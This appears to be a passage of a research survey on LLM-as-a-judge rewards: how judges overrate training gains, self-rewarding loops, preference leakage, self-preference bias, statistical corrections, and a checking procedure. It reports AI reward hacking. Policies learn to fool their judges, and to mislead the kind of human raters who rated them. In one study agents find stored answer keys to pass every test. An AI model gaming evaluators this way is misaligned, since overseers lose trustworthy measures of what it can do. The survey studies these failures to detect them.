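| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |
| The rules themselves | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All figures are percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of task. Wan and colleagues smoothed both pass rates over many training steps, so the table probably understates how much the rates had changed by the end of training.

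OS-Themis passed fewer attempts than the rules did throughout training, but it still overrated the gain because that shortfall shrank by 2.9 points as the policy trained. CUAJudge overrated the gain by far more, 25 points, but the 2.9 points are still 37% of the improvement that OS-Themis reported, compared with 31% for SeekJudge and 83% for CUAJudge. A developer who knew only that OS-Themis was too strict might wrongly take its reported gain for a cautious estimate.

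CUAJudge went from too strict to too lenient, so at some point its pass rate must have matched the rule-based pass rate. A check at that point would have made it look perfectly calibrated, even though it was severely overrating the gain.

The judges' designs may explain some of the difference. CUAJudge reads many screenshots at once. In a separate test, Wan and colleagues always gave it the one screenshot that settled the question, then added others from the same attempt. As they added more, the share of accepted attempts that had really succeeded fell from 56% to 45%. SeekJudge first condenses every step into a few lines of text, then queries one screenshot at a time until it has enough evidence for a verdict.

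Unlike the other judges, SeekJudge was also tuned to match the rules. Wan and colleagues fitted the formula for its final score to about 1,000 attempts by the untrained policy on tasks from the same three areas, using the rules' verdicts as labels. This may have made its scores agree with the rules more than its design alone would have.

SeekJudge was a good reward even though it overrated the gain. Wan and colleagues also trained a second policy, ByteDance's UI-TARS, and tested both policies on new tasks. Averaged over the two, training on SeekJudge gave a success rate of 29.8%, as measured by the rules, compared with 26.5% for training on the rules themselves and 24–25% for training on the other judges. The lead over the rules is nearly three times its standard error. But each of the three areas had only 12 to 24 training tasks and about as many test tasks, so the ranking might change with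 a broader selection.

#### When the exact check is wrong

The program that checks answers can also make mistakes. In one of Wang's examples, the policy correctly answers that Bob can shuck 240 oysters in 2 hours, but the program takes the last number in the sentence, which is 2, and marks the answer wrong. In a sample of 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, 17 were right. Most of the 17 came from the 7B judge's runs with the larger policy, so that judge was somewhat better than its measured false-positive rate suggests.

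The rules for computer tasks seem to err more often. Wan and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex judge about 1,000 attempts that rules had already marked, and Codex and the rules disagreed on 71. A person reviewed those 71 without knowing which verdict came from Codex, and sided with Codex on 48. So the rules were wrong on nearly 5% of all the attempts, which is about the size of the unconfirmed rise for SeekJudge.

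The unconfirmed rise may still not have been real, because an error in the rules that stays the same throughout training cancels out of the gain. But if the policy learned valid solutions that the rules don't recognise, the rules would understate the improvement. The comparison with Codex cannot show whether this happened, because it used a fixed set of attempts. To find out, a person would have to review the attempts from the start and end of training that SeekJudge accepted and the rules rejected.

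## When the judge is the policy itself or a close relative

In Zhou's main runs, one model both wrote and graded solutions to school mathematics problems, and checking them against the answer key showed that the model's apparent gain was false. Developers had mostly used such self-judging loops for general requests, which have no answer key, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the loops did poorly in mathematics. These loops are appealing because the judge can improve along with the policy, whereas a fixed judge may fall behind.

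### Three rounds of self-rewarding

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built an early loop of this kind. They produced the first model, M1, by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a version of the model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept the judgments that matched the human ranking.

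M1 then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5 three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair. DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced M2. M2 repeated the process, and DPO on the resulting 6,942 pairs produced M3. Without the judging examples, the model tended to give every answer a 4, and the first round yielded only 541 pairs.

| Measure | Scored by | M1 | M2 | M3 |
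|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | GPT-4 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Answer key | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | Answer key | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | Answer key | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |

GPT-4 gave higher scores in both rounds, while scores fell between M1 and M3 on seven of the nine benchmarks with known answers. The gain could still be real, because the model trained on general requests and could have improved only on those. But the average answer also more than doubled in length, and the AlpacaEval figures in the table aren't corrected for length.

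Yuan and colleagues also checked the gain themselves. Three of them compared each round's model with one trained only on the human-written answers, without knowing which model had written which answer. The advantage over that baseline grew from round to round, as it did when GPT-4 was the judge. The check supports the direction of the gain, but it used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of up to 14 points, which is too wide to confirm the gain's size.

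The model also became a slightly better judge. It ranked pairs of fixed answers the same way people did 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%, although its training included no new judging examples after M1.

### Judging the judgments

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, added training for the judge in the first two of their four rounds. Their model, Llama 3 8B, wrote seven answers per prompt and judged each 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the model acted as a meta-judge and compared its own judgments in pairs. DPO trained it towards the judgment that did best and away from the one that did worst.

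They also changed how the loop chose pairs of answers. It preferred the shortest answer among those with nearly the highest score and rejected the longest among those with nearly the lowest. Average length then stayed close to 2,000 characters.

After four rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5%, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on it. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, with margins of error of about two points. GPT-4 judged all of these results, and no people compared the answers.

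The judge got more lenient. Wu and colleagues had it mark a fixed set of answers by the original Llama model, and its average mark rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. The likely cause is the meta-judge, which after one round chose the judgment with the higher mark 98% of the time, up from 63%.

Leniency of this kind gives a self-judging loop a source of overrating that a fixed judge does not have. Let $J_t(y)$ be the average mark that the judge gives after round $t$ to a set of answers $y$, and let $y_0$ and $y_1$ be the answers from before and after training. The rise in the model's own marks is

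$$ J_1(y_1) - J_0(y_0) = \big[J_1(y_1) - J_1(y_0)\big] + \big[J_1(y_0) - J_0(y_0)\big]. $$

The second bracket is the change in the judge's marks for the old answers. In this experiment it was at least 0.6 points, so the policy's marks would have risen even if its answers had stayed the same. Marking the old answers again with the new judge removes this part of the error. The first bracket can still overstate the gain if the policy has learned to exploit the new judge.

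### One training run for answering and judging

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, trained both skills in a single GRPO run, with three kinds of task in each batch. On mathematics and programming problems, a program checks the answer. On sets of answers with a known ranking, the model marks every answer, and its reward is Kendall's $\tau$:

$$ \tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}. $$

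Four answers make six pairs, so a model that gets five pairs right and one wrong receives 0.67. On open-ended requests, the model writes eight answers and marks them all at once, and those marks are the rewards. The first 100 steps leave out open-ended requests so that the model learns to judge before it trains on its own marks.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B trained with URPO scored 44.84, compared with 42.24 for a policy trained with a separate generative reward model. On AIME, an American mathematics competition scored against an answer key, the URPO policy got 16.46% and the other policy 12.08%, a difference of 21 correct attempts out of 480.

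The AIME result is therefore reliable, but it is little evidence about self-judging, because a program supplied the reward for mathematics in both runs. Lu and colleagues also ran URPO without the open-ended requests, so the model never rewarded itself. This version averaged 35.0 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.7 for the full version and 32.7 for the policy with a separate judge. Practice at ranking labelled answers may have helped its reasoning, although it also spent a larger share of its training on mathematics.

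Results from other starting models make the mathematical advantage less certain:

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Mathematics, separate judge | Mathematics, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised training | 39.4 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| A Llama 3.1 8B variant | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

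GPT-4o rated URPO higher in all four settings, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. Scored against the answer keys, URPO led clearly in one setting, slightly in another and hardly at all in the other two. AlpacaEval and the mathematics benchmarks test different skills, so only human ratings, not the answer keys, could show whether GPT-4o overrated URPO's conversational ability.

Lu and colleagues also report that their model became a better judge than the separate one, scoring 85.15% on RewardBench against 83.55%. The 85.15% comes from the run without open-ended requests, not from the model that scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval. When they left out the labelled rankings instead, the RewardBench score was only 62.39%, so the model's ability to judge seems to have come from the labels, not from marking its own answers.

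### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a policy without being the same model. Developers often train a policy on answers written by a strong model, then use that model or a relative of it as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call the resulting inflation preference leakage. They distinguish three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training answers:

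- The two are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a small pretrained model on each teacher's answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other. For two students, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their win rates when their own teacher judges, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ their win rates when the other student's teacher does. The leakage score simplifies to

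$$ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_1 - b_1}{a_1 + b_1} + \frac{a_2 - b_2}{a_2 + b_2}\right). $$

If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is, the score is 20%. A better student wins more often with both judges, so differences in quality largely cancel out.

For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. That is equivalent to win rates of about 62% and 38% for evenly matched students. Li and colleagues then varied the relationship:

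| Judge's relation to the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's output, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's output, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The inflation was almost as large when a student of the judge wrote the training answers for a second student. But it did not appear with every pair of teachers. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen. One explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama judge answers similarly. The score measures how differently two judges rate the same students, so it doesn't capture any bias they share.

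The training method also made a large difference: the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students learned by DPO from the teacher's choices between answers. This kind of training is closer to using a judge as a reward. The lower score fits the SOTOPIA-π experiment, where most of the overrating came from imitating GPT-4's conversations and little from selecting the policy's own. A long run of reinforcement learning could leak more than this one round of DPO, since the policy keeps adapting to the judge.

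Part of the bias seems to come from style. A small classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time, while the judges did little better than chance when asked whether a text came from their own student. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers that another model had rewritten to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format had nearly the same effect.

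### A taste for predictable text

Preference leakage describes how a policy comes to resemble its judge, but it leaves open why the judge rewards the resemblance. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges like text they find easy to predict. The usual measure is perplexity,

$$ \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right), $$

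where $p$ is the probability that the judge assigns to each token $w_i$ of an answer with $n$ tokens. Low perplexity means that the judge would have been likely to write something similar itself.

Wataoka and colleagues first compared judges' choices with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. They measure GPT-4's self-preference as the difference between these rates, 0.52.

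An unbiased judge could also get a high score on this measure if its own answers are usually better. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and people choose the worse answer 8% of the time. They then prefer the other model's answer in 122 pairs, but they are wrong in 76 of those. A perfect judge would agree with them on only 38% of the 122 pairs and on more than 99% of the rest, which gives a "bias" of 0.62. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises a related problem with hard questions, where a judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. The paper proposes comparing how often this happens with how often the judge picks a wrong answer by a similarly capable model.

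The evidence on perplexity is better. Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's in each group. Four of the six models tested, including both Vicuna models, favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. This preference was about as strong whether or not the model had written either answer. The explanation remains untested on GPT-4, the judge with the highest self-preference score, because its perplexities were not available.

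In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated favouritism from quality by testing whether the same answers did better with a judge from their own model family than with other judges. They used models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and no judge saw its own output. Support for an answer was 6.7 percentage points higher on average when the judge came from the same family. Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the effect. Adjusting for how predictable the judge found each answer cut the family coefficient by 61%, but a significant part remained.

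Other results also suggest that predictability is only part of the cause. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges still favoured their own code among the quarter of outputs they found most predictable, but showed hardly any favouritism in that quarter for medical answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), identical text received different scores depending on whether a label named the judge or another model as its author. The text was equally predictable in both cases, so the judges must have responded to the label.

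### Following the writing and the taste through training

If post-training makes a model's writing more predictable and also strengthens its preference for predictable writing, the policy's writing and a related judge's preferences would both shift toward predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Every copy wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family's models.

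As expected, training made the stories more predictable. The trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7–9% less surprising per token than the base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24–25% less surprising. Surprise was measured with a model from the other family in each case.

Training hardly changed how predictability affected the judges' choices. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point. Ten prompts are too few to rule out a small change, but the upper bound was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Training had clearer effects on how the judges responded to length and order. When asked for the more creative story, the fully trained judges favoured length more strongly than their base models did and depended more on the order of the stories.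 None of the trained judges reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one picked the scrambled version 87% of the time.

This is good evidence against the idea that both drift together, at least for small models and short stories. Judges may still prefer predictable text, since the OLMo-2 base model already slightly preferred it. The stories given to each judge all came from other model families, so the results don't show whether judges favour their own.

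A judge whose preferences stay constant can still overrate a gain if training moves the writing toward those preferences. The OLMo-2 base model's probability of choosing a story rose by about 0.059 for each nat per token by which the story was less surprising to it. Supervised training made Zephyr's stories 0.52 nats per token less surprising to the same model. If lower surprise caused the higher probability, predictability alone would raise the probability of choosing Zephyr's stories by about three percentage points. A judge closely related to the policy could inflate the gain further, because training also made each family's stories especially familiar to that family's own trained model.

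Shared misunderstandings can inflate the measured gain even when the judge and the policy don't share the same tastes. A model that makes a mistake because it misunderstands a problem will probably accept the same mistake when it judges. Using a judge from another family reduces this risk but does not remove it, because unrelated models also share many errors.

### What would separate the explanations

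The explanations make different predictions. If the judge responds to authorship, changing the author's name should change the score. If it responds to copied style, rewriting the answer without changing its content should lower the score from a related judge more than the score from an unrelated one. But a rewrite also changes how predictable the text is, so Li and colleagues' result fits both the style and the predictability explanations. Telling them apart requires measuring each judge's perplexity on the text before and after the rewrite, and using human ratings to confirm that the quality stayed the same.

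Testing predictability separately requires pairs of answers that are equally good but not equally predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make such pairs with Zephyr. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. Sampling at a higher temperature, which increases the chance of picking unlikely tokens, made the stories less predictable but also worse. In one, a river "hasn't existed for centuries" although the map in the story shows it. The researchers also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, but two of the four less predictable ones they read were incoherent.

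They read eight pairs from the last two methods without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. They ran no judge on these pairs because a judge that made the same choices might just be picking the better stories. They suggest using a stronger writer or stories written by people, with human ratings of quality.

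## Estimating the real gain

To estimate how much a particular policy has improved, a developer needs trusted labels for some of the policy's answers, from people or an exact check, and a way to combine those labels with the judge's verdicts on the rest.

### Correcting the pass rate

The standard correction comes from epidemiology, where it turns the share of positive results on an imperfect medical test into an estimate of how many people are ill. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges that mark each answer right or wrong. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ its false-positive rate. The judge's pass rate is

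$$ p = at + (1-a)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{p - f}{t - f}. $$

People label a sample of answers to estimate $t$ and $f$. The judge then marks as many more answers as the developer likes, which gives $p$.

This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on both sets of answers. Lee and colleagues show that, unlike several alternatives, the formula still holds if one set contains a larger share of right answers than the other. But training can change the error rates, as it did for Zhou's fixed judge.

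The following example is invented. Training leaves the policy's accuracy at 0.30, but the judge's false-positive rate triples.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Right answers accepted | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Judge's pass rate | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy, corrected with the old error rates | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy, corrected with newly measured rates | 0.30 | 0.30 |

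The raw pass rate shows a false gain of 28 points, and correcting it with error rates measured before training increases the false gain to 47 points. The correction treats the whole rise as extra right answers, then divides it by $t - f = 0.6$ to allow for the judge's imperfect sensitivity. A developer who has only those old error rates would do better to leave the pass rate uncorrected.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two judges' raw verdicts put it 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 22 and 33 points. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Even in mathematics, where the error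 rates did not clearly differ between the models, the shared correction turned a practically equal result into a 6 to 9 point deficit for Gemma.

The error rates therefore have to come from the trained policy's own answers. That removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. After training, the judge in the example has $t - f = 0.2$, so the formula multiplies any error in the measured pass rate by five.

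### How much labelling a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference is another correction, and it avoids the division. The judge marks a large number of answers, people label some of them, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled answers from its overall average. With separate labels before and after training, the estimated gain is

$$ (\bar J_1 - \bar J_0) - (\bar e_1 - \bar e_0), $$

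where $\bar J$ is the judge's average verdict and $\bar e$ its average error on the labelled answers. In the example, this is $0.28 - (0.36 - 0.08) = 0$. The second bracket is an estimate of the overrating.

A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they follow the labels poorly. It was the most reliable method Fiedler tried, but for the biology questions it put Gemma ahead by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

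If people have to label the trained policy's answers anyway, a judge is useful only to the extent that it reduces the number of labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how far it can. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts and the true labels. For any unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box and draws its labelled answers at random, $n$ labels are worth at most

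$$ \frac{n}{1-\rho^2} $$

labels without a judge, however many answers the judge marks. Their main theorem states that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The judge can then at best halve the number of labels.

The condition describes a judge that is no better at judging than the policy is at answering, which is likely when a developer evaluates a new model with an older one. The saving can be larger if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the policy could cut the number of labels needed to a quarter. In tests on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It never exceeded a factor of two on MT-Bench, where GPT-4's verdicts stood in for experts'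 choices between chat answers.

The policy in the invented example is too weak to meet the theorem's condition, but the general formula still applies. Before training, $\rho^2$ is 0.32, so 200 human labels are worth up to 295. After training, $\rho^2$ is only 0.04, and the same number of labels is worth up to 208. If people label 200 answers from each version, their labels alone determine the gain to within about 9 points. Adding the judge narrows that to about 8 at best. The judge has become nearly useless for measuring the gain because the policy trained on its errors.

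von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, found a similarly small saving on systems that search for documents before answering a question. Their judge, GPT-4o mini, put the success rate at 52–57% when it was really 21%. They had full labels for 200 answers from one system, which gave an interval 12.5 points wide for its success rate. Adding the judge's verdicts on 5,000 more answers narrowed it to 11.5, about what the correlation formula predicts for such a judge. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly, so some of the judge's apparent false positives may have been right answers in different words.

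Lee and colleagues' correction can do worse than ignoring the judge and using the same human labels directly. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be more than 85% accurate for the correction to do better. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

#### Agreement says little about the error

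A judge that usually agrees with people can still be far off on a model's average score. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the labels on 85% of answers can overstate the score by up to 15 points if all its mistakes are false positives, or understate it by up to 15 if they are all false negatives. In the worst case, the judge is off by 15 points in one direction before training and 15 in the other afterwards, so the measured gain is wrong by 30 points.

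The error can also hide a real gain. Suppose that a judge answers yes-or-no questions itself and scores other models by whether their answers match. If a policy is already right wherever the judge is right, it can improve only on questions that the judge gets wrong. Each improvement lowers its score, so the judge ranks better policies lower.

### How many comparisons people need to make

Developers mostly need to compare versions of a policy that are close in quality, such as two saved copies from the same training run, and judges are least reliable at this. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) reports that every judge tested correlated poorly with people when the systems performed similarly. A judge can look much better in a standard test, because such tests include systems that differ widely and are easy to rank. The paper also reports that comparing every system with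 one fixed opponent works well only for systems within a certain range of ability. A policy may leave that range as it improves.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which discusses using language models to judge search results, recommends measuring agreement label by label for a similar reason. Two sets of labels can rank systems in nearly the same order while disagreeing about many individual results.

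People can detect small differences too, but only with many comparisons. Suppose they prefer the trained policy's answer in a share $w$ of the pairs that are not ties. The number of untied pairs needed to distinguish $w$ from one half is about

$$ n = \left( \frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w - 0.5} \right)^2. $$

This gives a two-sided test a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of finding a real one.

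| True win rate, ties excluded | Untied comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Ties increase the number of prompts needed. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, people declared a tie in about 41% of pairs, and at that rate a developer needs about 1,300 prompts to obtain 780 untied verdicts. Having three people rate the same 260 pairs is not equivalent, because it reduces the noise in each verdict but does not show how the policy performs on other prompts. Larger gains can be established with far fewer pairs, as Weng and colleagues did with 150.

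### When systems contain the judge

Finding a judge that the policy cannot exploit may not spare a developer repeated human studies. Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that such a judge would not stay reliable for long. She writes about search and systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Developers use judges to evaluate these systems and also as parts of them, where a judge can reorder search results, filter training data or label examples.

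The argument starts with a judge that agrees well with people on existing systems. Developers adopt it as an evaluator, then find that their systems improve if they build the same kind of judge into them. The systems on the leaderboard now differ from the ones on which people checked the judge. Their scores partly reflect how well they reproduce the judge's verdicts, and developers cannot detect this from the original check. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword search method. BM25 would then get a perfect score without being a perfect search engine.

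More elaborate evaluators have the same weakness. An evaluator may use an ensemble of judges, hidden labels or varied prompts, but developers can build any of these into their systems too. University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the argument, adds judges from different model families to the list. Zhou's experiment fits the argument, since the policy learned to fool all three of its judges at once.

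Dietz cites studies in which people assessed the results and found real gains. In one, researchers used UMBRELA, a judge of relevance, to reorder results that systems had submitted to the 2024 round of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. Human assessors rated the new order better for several of the systems. In another study, a judge that weighs several criteria also improved results. The paper presents no new data and gives no effect sizes, so it supports the claim that these gains exist but doesn't show how large they are.

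Reordering is also a mild form of optimisation. The judge chooses among documents that already exist, as in best-of-n sampling, while a policy in reinforcement learning can write new text to suit the judge. The gains that humans confirmed in search therefore don't show that a long training run against the same judge would produce equally reliable gains.

Dietz recommends that people judge the current systems afresh in every round of development. She argues that developers cannot build human judgment into a system the way they can build in a judge model. This is true of new verdicts, which do not exist until people have read the answers, but less true of people's general tastes. Developers try to build in those tastes when they train a reward model on past human labels, and Wen and colleagues' policies learned to mislead the kind of people who rated them.

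### Judges that go out of date

A judge can become less accurate even if no policy has trained against it. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems. One set of solutions came from weaker models, which solved about 25% of the problems, and the other from stronger models, which solved about 45%.

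Every judge trained on the weaker models' solutions was less accurate on the stronger models' solutions. Stronger models may make subtler mistakes, which could explain part of the drop. But judges trained on the stronger models' solutions did better on the same test pairs, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so outdated training data was at least part of the cause. Training an old judge further on new solutions recovered most of the loss for two of the three models tested. Nearly all the judges also did worse on problems that had not appeared in their training.

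As in a self-judging loop, a developer who updates the judge has to mark the old answers again with the new one.

Tuning a judge's prompt can also make the judge look more accurate than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After Wahi tuned its prompt on 15 directories of code, its ratings matched the reference ratings for 80% of those directories but only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include those 15, the judge matched the reference ratings for 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

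Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but the source of the labels also changed. Senior engineers had rated the 15 directories, while another model, adjusted to match the engineers, had rated the other 39, so the lower figure mostly measures agreement with that model. The 80% was also imprecise, since 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 55% to 93%.

### A procedure for checking a training run

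The most important decisions come before training. The developer sets aside prompts that neither the policy nor the judge will see in training or tuning, saves the starting policy's answers to them, and decides how to count ties. The size of the sample that people will judge depends on the smallest gain worth having. If a win rate of 55% without ties would justify releasing the new policy, a sample of 100 prompts is far too small.

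After training, people compare the old and new answers to those prompts in random order, without knowing which is which. If the task has right and wrong answers, an exact check or expert labels can replace their preferences. The labelled answers should be a random sample of all the answers, because those the judge accepted can't show how many right answers it rejects. The same labels also give the judge's current error rates and an estimate of how much it overrates the gain.

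Next, a new judge compares the same answers in both orders. It should not have supplied rewards, filtered training data or helped choose between versions of the policy, and it should preferably come from another model family. It should also judge without the training rubric. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that a shared rubric can inflate agreement between judges, which may agree because they respond to the same superficial features. If the new judge can solve a task, it should give its own answer before it sees the policy's. The new judge is most useful when its disagreement with the training judge warns of a problem, and its agreement cannot replace the human sample.

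Someone also has to read the answers. A random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a fault that affects 3% of answers. Reading many answers in a row also exposes repetition, such as the shared opening line in Raychev and colleagues' experiment. Besides the random sample, that person should read the answers with the highest marks and those on which the judges disagree most, since these are likely to contain a trick.

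The evaluation software needs checking as well. In one of Wahi's runs, an automatic optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, the software silently recorded a 3 for every rating, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was close to the human average. The system then selected the broken prompt as the best. In other runs, agents found stored answer keys and passed all 47 test cases, while the same agent without file access passed 68%. One of the 47 cases had a faulty reference answer that no honest agent would give, so passing it exposed the cheating. Wahi now plants such impossible cases deliberately. A developer could test a judge similarly by mixing in answers known to be bad, such as a refusal based on an invented rule.

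The stopping rule should depend on people or exact checks, not on the training judge's score. At fixed intervals, a small group of raters compares the latest version with the best one so far, and training stops after two comparisons in a row without a win. Requiring two failures makes one unlucky sample less likely to end a useful run. Wahi's system warns when the score on the training cases rises but the score on held-out cases does not. But most of its held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case could change the result by 12 to 25 points.

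Some of the best version's lead in these checks is probably luck. The final human comparison should therefore use prompts that played no part in choosing that version, and most of the rating budget should go to this comparison. If people do not prefer the chosen version to the starting policy by more than the margin of error, the comparison has not shown a gain, even if every judge model scores the chosen version higher. There may still be a gain too small for that sample to detect.
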